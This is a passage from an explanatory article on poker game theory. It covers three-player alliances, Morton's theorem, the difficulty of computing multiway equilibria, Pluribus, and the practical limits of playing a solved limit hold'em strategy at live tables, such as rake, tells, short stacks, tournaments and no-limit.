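| Third | +0.12 | +0.016 |

The third player has the best seat and by far the most to lose from an alliance between the other two. Averaged over the three seats, the guaranteed result is a loss of about 0.042 of an ante per hand.

How much an alliance gains often depends on whether its members can coordinate their random choices. In the majority game, two allies who secretly agree to choose the same number, 0 or 1 with equal probability, hold the third player to an average of −1/2. Buck and colleagues analyze the same game at double stakes and show that without this coordination the allies can't force any loss on an opponent who knows how often each of them chooses each number. In the reversed game, however, the allies need only agree once on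 who chooses 0 and who chooses 1.

The same researchers solved a simple three-player poker game called Guts. Each player antes one chip and receives a random number between 0 and 1, then all three simultaneously decide whether to hold or drop. A lone holder takes the pot. If several hold, the highest number wins the pot and each of the other holders must match it. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player holds with a number above about 0.707.

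Two coordinated allies can win about 0.0056 of an ante per round from the third player. Most of the time, both hold with any number above about 0.68. But in one round out of eight, one ally holds with every number and the other only with numbers above about 0.86. The allies must jointly choose the round and the roles at random. If they choose independently, their advantage disappears against an opponent who knows their strategies.

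These games are tiny and the alliance's advantage varies widely between them, so they don't give an estimate for hold'em. They do show that an alliance can, on average, beat a player who makes no mistakes, which no opponent can do in the heads-up game.

### A bad call that costs someone else

An opponent's choice can hurt a player even when nobody is cooperating. Poker players know one common case as Morton's theorem, after Andy Morton, who described it in the 1990s.

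Suppose three players are left on the turn, and the shared cards are K♠ 8♥ 5♥ 2♣. You hold A♦ K♣, for a pair of kings. Bea holds A♥ J♥ and needs one of the nine remaining hearts. Cal holds 8♣ 7♣ and needs the 8♠, 8♦, 7♠ or 7♦. Any of 42 cards could come on the river. The pot holds 12 bb, with each player having put in 3 bb before the flop and 1 bb on the flop. You bet 2 bb and Bea calls. For simplicity, suppose nobody bets on the river.

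If Cal calls, the pot is 18 bb and Cal wins it with 4 of 42 cards. The call costs 2 bb and returns 1.71 bb on average, so it loses an average of 0.29 bb compared with folding.

If Cal folds, you win a pot of 16 bb with 33 cards, including four that would otherwise have given Cal the pot. If Cal calls, you win 18 bb with only 29 cards. Cal's call therefore lowers your expected share of the pot from 12.57 bb to 12.43 bb.

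| | Effect of Cal's call, compared with a fold |
|---|---|
| You | −0.14 bb |
| Bea | +0.43 bb |
| Cal | −0.29 bb |

Bea wins with the same nine hearts either way, and the pot is 2 bb bigger. So Bea gains everything Cal loses by making the mistake, plus some of your money.

With P bb in the pot before the bet, Cal's call is a mistake if P is below 15, and it hurts you if P is above 10.5. Between those two numbers, Cal's mistake hurts you. This can't happen in a heads-up pot, because every chip that a bad call loses on average goes to the only other player. At a multiway table those chips may go to someone else, so an equilibrium player can't count on profiting from the mistakes of weak opponents.

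### Why multiway equilibria are hard to compute

The linear programs that solve two-player games don't work with three players. Each player's best response then depends on the product of the other two players' weights, which are all unknown, so the problem is no longer linear.

Being zero-sum doesn't help either. Adding a third player who makes no decisions, but covers the other two players' combined gains and losses, turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game with the same equilibria. In Nash's matching game, for example, the third player pays each of the others 1 after a match and collects 10 from each after a mismatch. As Brown and Sandholm point out, solving three-player zero-sum games must therefore be at least as hard as solving two-player games in general. Computer scientists have proved that the general two-player problem is PPAD-complete, and most believe that no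 efficient method exists for it.

CFR, the self-play method behind the heads-up solution, will run with any number of players, but its proof doesn't extend beyond two. The proof requires a fixed strategy to earn the same on average against a series of opposing strategies as against their average. With two or more opponents this can fail, because averaging each opponent's strategy separately discards any correlation between their choices. Suppose that in the majority game both opponents choose 0 in every odd iteration and 1 in every even one. A player who always chooses 0 then averages −1/2. But each opponent's average strategy is a coin toss, and against two independent coin tosses the same player averages 0.

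The multiplayer games that recent work has solved exactly are still small. Three-player Kuhn poker has 48 information sets and a game tree of 601 nodes. In *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) could solve it quickly only after removing dominated actions, and the same method had not solved the full game after 24 hours. In *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) derived limits on how large some of the unknowns could be, which left the solver less to search and let it solve the full game in 0.6 to 17 seconds.

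Adding one card to the deck raises the number of information sets to 60. An eight-hour run failed to solve that game, and Ganzfried knows of no exact method that can (*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, 2026). Three-player limit hold'em has about 5 × 10¹⁷ information sets, roughly 1,600 times as many as the heads-up game.

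The remaining option is to approximate an equilibrium. Ganzfried measured how much any one player could gain by changing strategy alone, and tested a new method that reduces the players' possible gains step by step. In the five-card game, CFR did extremely well for a few hundred iterations and then got considerably worse, while the new method improved almost continuously until the largest possible gain was 0.0016 of a chip. In the six-card game, CFR beat the new method. The best results came from starting with fictitious play, an older procedure in which each player repeatedly responds to the others' average past play, and then switching to the new method. This combination brought the largest possible gain below 0.0001 of a chip.

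In a heads-up game, if neither player can gain much by changing strategy alone, there is also a limit on how much each can lose on average by keeping their strategy. With three players, the same condition doesn't limit a player's losses if an opponent changes strategy anyway, or if the opponents are following a different equilibrium.

### What works in practice

Programs built with these methods have nevertheless done well at multiway tables. Szafron and colleagues report that CFR produced the winning strategies in three-player limit hold'em events at the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales caution in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) that few programs entered, that their quality is uncertain, and that nobody knows whether the winning strategies were close to an equilibrium.

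They ran a cleaner test in three-player Kuhn poker, where exact equilibria are available. Their program used one of the robust strategies that Szafron and colleagues had recommended, and it played against ten programs from a university class, ranging from neural networks to hand-written rules. Every group of three played the same cards in all six seating orders. The equilibrium program finished first, about a tenth ahead of the runner-up. The student programs were not expert players and were not working together against it, so this shows only that an equilibrium strategy can do well against ordinary opposition.

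The strongest evidence comes from six-player no-limit hold'em. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, a program they built to beat strong human players consistently rather than to find an equilibrium, because no theory establishes the right goal for such a game. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) explains that an equilibrium strategy can lose when there are more than two players.

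Pluribus first trained by playing against copies of itself, using a version of CFR that samples parts of the game. This took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $144 at cloud prices. The resulting strategy was coarse, so after the first betting round the program searched for a better one during play. The search assumed that each opponent could switch among four ways of playing the rest of the hand, which discouraged plans that work against only one of those ways.

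Brown and Sandholm tested it in two ways, using AIVAT to take out much of the luck.

| Match | Hands | Pluribus's win rate (mbb/g) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Pluribus and five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus and one professional | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

In the first match, five players a day came from a group of thirteen professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. The match lasted twelve days, and the players shared $50,000 according to their results. In the second match, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands. Elias lost 40 mbb/g and Ferguson lost 25, though Ferguson's loss could have been luck.

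Both results are statistically significant by the researchers' one-sided test of whether Pluribus was winning, but the size of its edge is much less certain. For the first match, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/g.

The matches also avoided most of the dangers described above. The professionals played under aliases and did not know who else was taking part, which made an alliance unlikely. The copies of Pluribus could not deliberately cooperate, because the program had no information about who its opponents were and did not adapt to them. The matches showed that a fixed strategy from self-play can beat experts who are each playing for themselves. They did not test how Pluribus would do against two experts working together, or against a table that had studied its strategy for months.

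## Using the strategy at a live table

With only two players, nobody can form an alliance against the equilibrium player, so the break-even guarantee applies again. But the guarantee assumes no house fee, deep stacks, hidden cards and a player who never strays from the strategy. Real games usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Some departures cost an amount the player can calculate in advance, while others can void the guarantee.

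### The house fee

Poker rooms charge either a fee per hand or a *rake*, which is money the house takes from the pot. Either charge makes the two players' combined result negative, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Before these charges, the equilibrium player still at least breaks even on average, so their worst-case average loss is the amount they pay the house.

Suppose the big blind is $20 and the house takes $3 from every pot. If each player wins half the pots, each pays an average of $1.50 per hand, and

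1.50 / 20 = 0.075 bb, or 75 mbb/g.

A fee of 75 mbb/g costs each player 750 bb over 10,000 hands, or $15,000 with a $20 big blind. Cepheus won 87 mbb/g from the strongest fifth of its visitors, which the fee would reduce to 12. Its 22 mbb/g edge over Polaris 2008 would become a loss of 53 mbb/g. A player who breaks even before the fee would eventually lose any bankroll, and 1,000 bb would last about 13,000 hands on average.

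Published fees can be just as high. Under *Hold-em*, the undated rules of Old Cayucos Tavern, a California cardroom, the dealer pays $3 before the first card of every hand. Heads-up players take turns as dealer, so each pays $1.50 per hand on average, as in the example. Under St. Charles Place's *Game Rules*, also undated, the dealer pays $1 when four or fewer people are playing. The table shows what such fees cost each player.

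| Stakes | Big blind | $3 per hand | $1 per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2/$4 | $2 | 750 mbb/g | 250 mbb/g |
| $10/$20 | $10 | 150 mbb/g | 50 mbb/g |
| $20/$40 | $20 | 75 mbb/g | 25 mbb/g |
| $100/$200 | $100 | 15 mbb/g | 5 mbb/g |

At $2/$4, the $3 fee costs as much as folding every hand would in a game with no fee. At $10/$20, even the $1 fee cancels the 50 mbb/g that professionals aim to win.

A fee on the dealer can also make the dealer's seat the worse one. At $20/$40, the dealer's seat is worth about $1.77 before the fee and −$1.23 after it, which is still better than the other seat's −$1.77. At $10/$20, the dealer's seat is worth −$2.11 after the fee and the other seat −$0.89.

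The only ways to deal with the house fee are to play for higher stakes, find a game with a lower fee or choose opponents whose mistakes cost them more than the fee. A private game without a fee is zero-sum, as the break-even guarantee assumes.

### Fees that change the right strategy

A fee that each player owes regardless of how the hand goes doesn't change the equilibrium. It lowers every possible result in a given seat by the same amount, so each player's best response stays the same. The $3 dealer fee at Old Cayucos Tavern works this way.

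Rake is different because the winner of the pot pays it. In the miniature hand from the first section, the bettor holds a jack or a king, the caller holds a queen, and each has put in one chip. The table shows how different fees change the equilibrium.

| Fee | Jacks the bettor bluffs with | Bets the caller calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Same amount from both players before the deal | 33.3% | 66.7% |
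| 0.2 chips from each pot | 35.7% | 64.3% |
| 10% of each pot | 38.5% | 64.3% |

With a 10% rake, the house takes 0.4 chips from a pot of 4, so a successful call wins 1.6 chips instead of 2. If the bettor bluffs with a share b of jacks, the caller is indifferent between calling and folding when 1.6b − 2 = −(1 + b), which gives b = 1/2.6. The bettor can bluff more often than without rake because a successful call wins less, and the caller calls less often because a successful bluff also wins less.

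In hold'em the adjustment for rake is usually small. A player who must call 2 bb on the river to win a pot of 10 bb needs to win 16.7% of the time without rake and 17.5% with a 5% rake. If there is no more betting, a player who calls a raise before the flop needs to win 25% of the time without rake and 26.3% with it. In practice, this means folding a few of the weakest hands that the solved strategy would call with.

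A percentage rake also makes the total lost to the house depend on the size of the pot, so the game no longer has a single value and the theory behind the computed solution no longer strictly applies. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) tested the effect of this kind of change by adding rewards or penalties to the results of a small two-player hold'em game. It reports that CFR's strategies were generally further from equilibrium as the adjustment grew, but much closer than the theory guarantees. The method clearly failed to converge to an exact equilibrium only with the largest adjustment, 35%. These adjustments were not rake, but the results suggest that solvers can handle a modest rake.

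California doesn't let cardrooms charge a percentage fee. The state law, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires a room to set its fee before each hand begins, but allows the room to waive the fee during a hand if its published rules provide for this. If a room waived the fee whenever a hand ended before the flop, the two players together would save money by ending more hands early, and the equilibrium would change.

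### Too many situations to memorize

The guarantee requires a player to follow the strategy exactly, but the full strategy covers 13.8 trillion decision points, even after combining those that differ only by swapping suits. Reading one per second would take about 440,000 years.

A dedicated player could learn the pre-flop strategy, which has 1,352 entries, one for each combination of eight betting situations and 169 starting hands. The flop alone has 1,755 different boards and 70 betting situations, or 122,850 combinations, and each needs a rule for as many as 1,176 private hands.

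Players therefore learn simplified *ranges*, meaning sets of hands to play in a particular way. They might treat all flops with one high card and no likely draws alike, or sort their hands into strong, medium, drawing and weak. *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies* (2016) automated this by training a program to turn the strength of a player's hand, relative to what the opponent may hold, into simple betting rules. The rules are easy to follow, but the paper left measuring their exploitability in a full game to future work, so it doesn't show how much the simplification weakens play.

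A simplified range is a form of abstraction, so a player who uses one loses accuracy in the same way as a program that groups hands. The Alberta group's 2011 program used an abstraction far more detailed than anyone could memorize and was still exploitable for 106 mbb/g. A person is probably more exploitable than that, though few opponents could find all the weaknesses.

### What unmixed strategies cost

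Many players also simplify by always taking the same action with a given hand. In *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games*, Farina and Sandholm (2021) measured the loss from doing so in eight river situations from a 2017 no-limit match between four top professionals and the program Libratus. For each, they searched for the *deterministic* strategy (one that never randomizes) that does best against a perfect opponent.

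The best deterministic strategy guaranteed at least 98.26% of the game value in every case. Mixing matters less in hold'em than in Kuhn poker because a hold'em player has many possible hands. A player who should bluff a third of the time can bluff every time with one third of the weak hands and never with the rest, much as the first player in Borel's game can bluff without randomizing.

A computer search found these strategies, taking between ten minutes and 17 hours per situation. Each situation covered a single betting round, with the players' possible holdings fixed in advance and only a limited set of bet sizes allowed. The result is encouraging for human players, but it is not an estimate of the cost over a whole hand of limit hold'em.

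Rounding a mixed strategy, by always choosing the most likely action for each hand, can make a player easier to exploit. If every weak hand should bluff a third of the time, rounding eliminates all the bluffs. In full limit hold'em, rounding one University of Alberta program raised its exploitability from 235 to 437 mbb/g. Removing only the actions that the program took less than 5% of the time raised it to 244.

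The same rounding improved a Carnegie Mellon program, from 464 to 350 mbb/g. It probably helped because both programs came from simplified games, and some of the Carnegie Mellon program's rare actions were errors caused by the simplification. A strategy as accurate as Cepheus has few such errors to remove. A player who studies it should therefore drop the rarest actions first and, where a decision is close to even, divide the hands between the two actions so that the overall frequencies stay about right.

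### Randomizing at the table

Farina and Sandholm describe humans as "notoriously bad" at randomizing. Even a player who remembers the right frequency may not achieve it by instinct. In the miniature hand, bluffing 10 percentage points too often lowers the bettor's guaranteed result by 0.05 of a chip per hand, and bluffing 10 points too rarely lowers it by 0.10.

A player can use the second hand of a watch to randomize decisions. To bluff one time in three, the player bluffs if the second hand is in the first 20 seconds of the minute. To call two times in three, the player calls if it is in the first 40.

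A clock works for timing bluffs only if the opponent can't see it. Suppose the bettor uses a clock on the wall and the caller knows the rule. When the clock shows a bluffing moment, the bettor bets with every jack, so the caller calls. At other times, the bettor never bluffs, so the caller folds. The bettor averages zero in both cases, instead of the third of a chip that mixing was supposed to guarantee.

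The player can randomize more privately by using the suits of their own cards. An ace and a king of different suits can come in twelve combinations, and three of them include the ace of spades. A player who wants to raise with this hand a quarter of the time can do so by raising only when the ace is a spade.

Choosing actions by suit gives exactly the right frequency before the flop, because no suit is better than another. On later rounds, an opponent who knows the rule can expect slightly more spades after a raise. Using a different suit for different hands reduces this imbalance.

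### Solvers, charts and advisers

Online poker sites treat bots and *real-time assistance* (software that advises a player during a hand) as cheating. They can ban players and confiscate their winnings, though enforcement varies. Looking up the current hand in Cepheus's published strategy would count as real-time assistance. Players can study solver output between sessions but must play from memory.

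Live poker rooms also restrict help from other people. Golden Nugget's *Live-Action Rules 2025* (2025) permit only one participant per hand, so a friend can't advise from behind the chair. Each room sets its own rules on phones, smartwatches and printed charts, so a player should ask before bringing any of them to the table. A plain watch is less likely to cause a dispute than a smartwatch that can run software.

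Because of these restrictions, a live player can't claim Cepheus's guarantee of losing at most 0.986 mbb/g. That guarantee applies to the complete strategy, and the rules effectively require a player to use an imperfect copy.

### Tells and other leaks

The proof assumes that the opponent learns nothing beyond what the rules reveal. At a table, a player may also give away information through *tells*, such as posture, speech, chip handling, or the time they take to act. Even an unreliable tell is valuable against equilibrium play, because an equilibrium often leaves the opponent indifferent between two actions, and a little information is enough to make one of them better.

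In the miniature hand, suppose the caller can guess from the bettor's manner whether a bet comes from a jack or a king, and is right with probability q, whichever card it is. The caller calls after guessing "jack" and folds after guessing "king". If q is above one half, the equilibrium bettor's average falls from 1/3 to

1/3 − (q − 1/2).

A caller who is right 60% of the time reduces the bettor's profit by 0.1 chips per hand, or nearly a third, and one who is right 83% of the time eliminates it.

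The best defense against tells is a fixed routine, such as waiting the same few seconds before every action, putting chips in the same way, and saying nothing about the hand. A player who randomizes with a watch should look at it before every decision, because looking only when the strategy calls for mixing would reveal that the player holds a hand with a close decision.

House rules cover some information leaks. Golden Nugget bars players from deliberately acting out of turn to influence the action, and may hold them to statements such as "if you bet, then I will raise." At St. Charles Place, if the house dealer accidentally exposes one of a player's cards, that player gets a replacement. Both players then know one card that neither can hold, so the odds differ slightly from those in the solved game. This happens too rarely to matter much, and it affects only one hand each time.

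Cheating is far more serious, because an opponent who can see the player's cards, through marked cards or a helper, can win on average against any strategy. An equilibrium player can easily miss this, because the strategy ignores past results. If a cheat wins 200 mbb/g, the player's expected loss takes about 2,400 hands to reach the 95% margin for luck. A loss that large over that many hands is a reason to stop playing, because the game is unlikely to be both honest and played correctly.

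### Stacks, raises and blinds

In the solved game, both players have enough chips to cover every bet, which takes 24 bb each. St. Charles Place lists minimum buy-ins of $200 (20 bb) for its $10/$20 game and $60 (10 bb) for its $6/$12 game. A player who runs out of chips during a hand is all-in and stays in until the showdown without having to call further bets.

Short stacks change the value of hands that depend on later betting. Suppose the pot holds 6 bb on the turn, the opponent bets their last 2 bb, and you need one of nine cards out of 46 to make a winning flush. Calling wins 8 bb with nine cards and loses 2 bb with the other 37, so it loses 0.04 bb on average compared with folding. If the opponent has chips left and would call another 2 bb bet on the river whenever you make the flush, calling on the turn gains 0.35 bb on average. A strategy computed for deep stacks may therefore call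 with hands that lose money against a short stack.

The shorter stack limits how much both players can bet, so a short-stacked opponent affects even a player with plenty of chips. The effect is small at 20 bb, because the stack usually runs out only after three rounds of maximum betting. It grows quickly below 10 bb, where a few bets can use up the whole stack. The simplest precaution is to agree that both players will start every hand with at least 24 bb.

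The number of raises allowed also needs checking. Old Cayucos Tavern allows three per round, as in the solved game, but St. Charles Place does not cap raises when only two players remain. At an uncapped table, a player can call instead of making the third raise. The opponent then cannot make a fourth, so the solved strategy covers every situation the player faces. This change makes the strategy more exploitable, by an amount that only a new best-response calculation could determine. Before the flop, it costs the dealer almost nothing, because Cepheus almost never makes the third raise in that position.

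The blinds may also differ from those in the solved game. At St. Charles Place's $3/$6 game, the small blind is $1, a third of the big blind instead of half, so the dealer loses less by folding and should fold more hands. In the solved game, the dealer posts the small blind, but both rooms' written hold'em rules assign it to the player after the dealer and mention no exception for two players, so a player should confirm who posts it heads-up.

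### Opponents who leave

An opponent can leave a cash game at any time, but the break-even guarantee holds even against one who quits while ahead. Ignoring fees, an equally good opponent who leaves after winning 20 bb or losing 100 bb finishes ahead in about five sessions out of six but breaks even on average.

The exception to the break-even guarantee is an opponent who plays one more hand as dealer, the better seat. An opponent who wins the draw to deal first can play that hand and leave, but one who loses the draw can never get ahead in turns as dealer. The opponent's gain is therefore at most about 89 cents per session on average at $20/$40. Agreeing in advance to play an even number of hands prevents this. At Old Cayucos Tavern, the tactic would not be profitable because the dealer's $3 fee is larger than the gain.

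Ending a session early costs the equilibrium player more against a weak opponent, because they lose the profit they would have made on the remaining hands. The break-even guarantee doesn't cover that profit, but the profit is the main reason to play in a game with a fee.

### Tournaments

Tournament chips don't convert into money at a fixed rate, because prizes depend on finishing order. The usual way to estimate a stack's worth is the *Independent Chip Model* (ICM), which assumes that a player's chance of finishing first equals their share of the chips, then applies the same rule to the remaining players for each lower place.

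Li and Huang (2026), in *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs*, studied a tournament with three players left and prizes of $750,000, $250,000 and nothing. With equal stacks, each is worth $333,333 under ICM. Suppose two of the players go all-in against each other with equal chances of winning.

- The winner has two thirds of the chips and a stack worth 2/3 × $750,000 + 1/3 × $250,000 = $583,333.
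- The loser gets nothing.
- The third player, who didn't play the hand, goes from $333,333 to $416,667.

The two players in the hand each average $291,667, a loss of $41,667, even though neither loses chips on average. A player would need to win about 57% of the time to justify the risk. Breaking even in chips therefore doesn't guarantee breaking even in money, and playing against two opponents raises separate problems.

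The Independent Chip Model (ICM) is an approximation because it ignores who is about to post the blinds. Li and Huang calculated the effect of position in a tournament where players could only go all-in or fold. When each player had 15 chips and the blinds were 1 and 2, the dealer's position was worth $18,595 more than the big blind's. Strategies that accounted for such differences earned an average of $214 more per hand than those based on ICM. Their all-in rates differed from the ICM strategies' by an average of 14%, and by 32% for the dealer.

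Once two players remain, each is guaranteed at least $250,000, and they compete for the other $500,000. Under ICM, each chip is again worth a fixed amount of money, and the game is zero-sum. The limit strategy applies here as long as both players have at least 24 bb and the betting stays limit.

Rising blinds soon make the stacks short, and a short-stacked game needs its own solution. In *A Near-Optimal Strategy for a Heads-Up No-Limit Texas Hold'em Poker Tournament*, Miltersen and Sørensen analyzed the last stage of a tournament with blinds of 300 and 600 and only 8,000 chips in total. The shorter stack could never exceed 4,000 chips, or 6.7 bb. They still could not compute an exactly optimal strategy, so they computed an approximation.

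### No-limit games

A strategy computed for limit hold'em doesn't work in no-limit. It has no entry for most of the bets a player would face there, and its frequencies depend on the pot usually being several times larger than the bet.

In a river pot of 8 bb, the simple formula from Kuhn poker gives a calling frequency of four in five against a limit bet of 2 bb and one in six against a no-limit bet of 40 bb. If the opponent bets 40 bb only with winning hands, a player who still calls four times in five loses an average of 32 bb per bet by calling, compared with 6.7 bb for a player who calls one time in six.

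Lisý and Bowling show how much more a bad strategy can lose when bets have no fixed size. Always calling is exploitable for 1,163 mbb/g in the limit game and about 50,000 mbb/g in no-limit with stacks of 200 bb. In no-limit, an opponent can wait until all the cards are out and go all-in whenever they are more likely than not to have the better hand.

Strong no-limit programs also work differently from Cepheus, which looks up every decision in a finished strategy. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how Libratus starts from a precomputed strategy for a simplified game, then solves a more detailed version of the later part of each hand while playing it.
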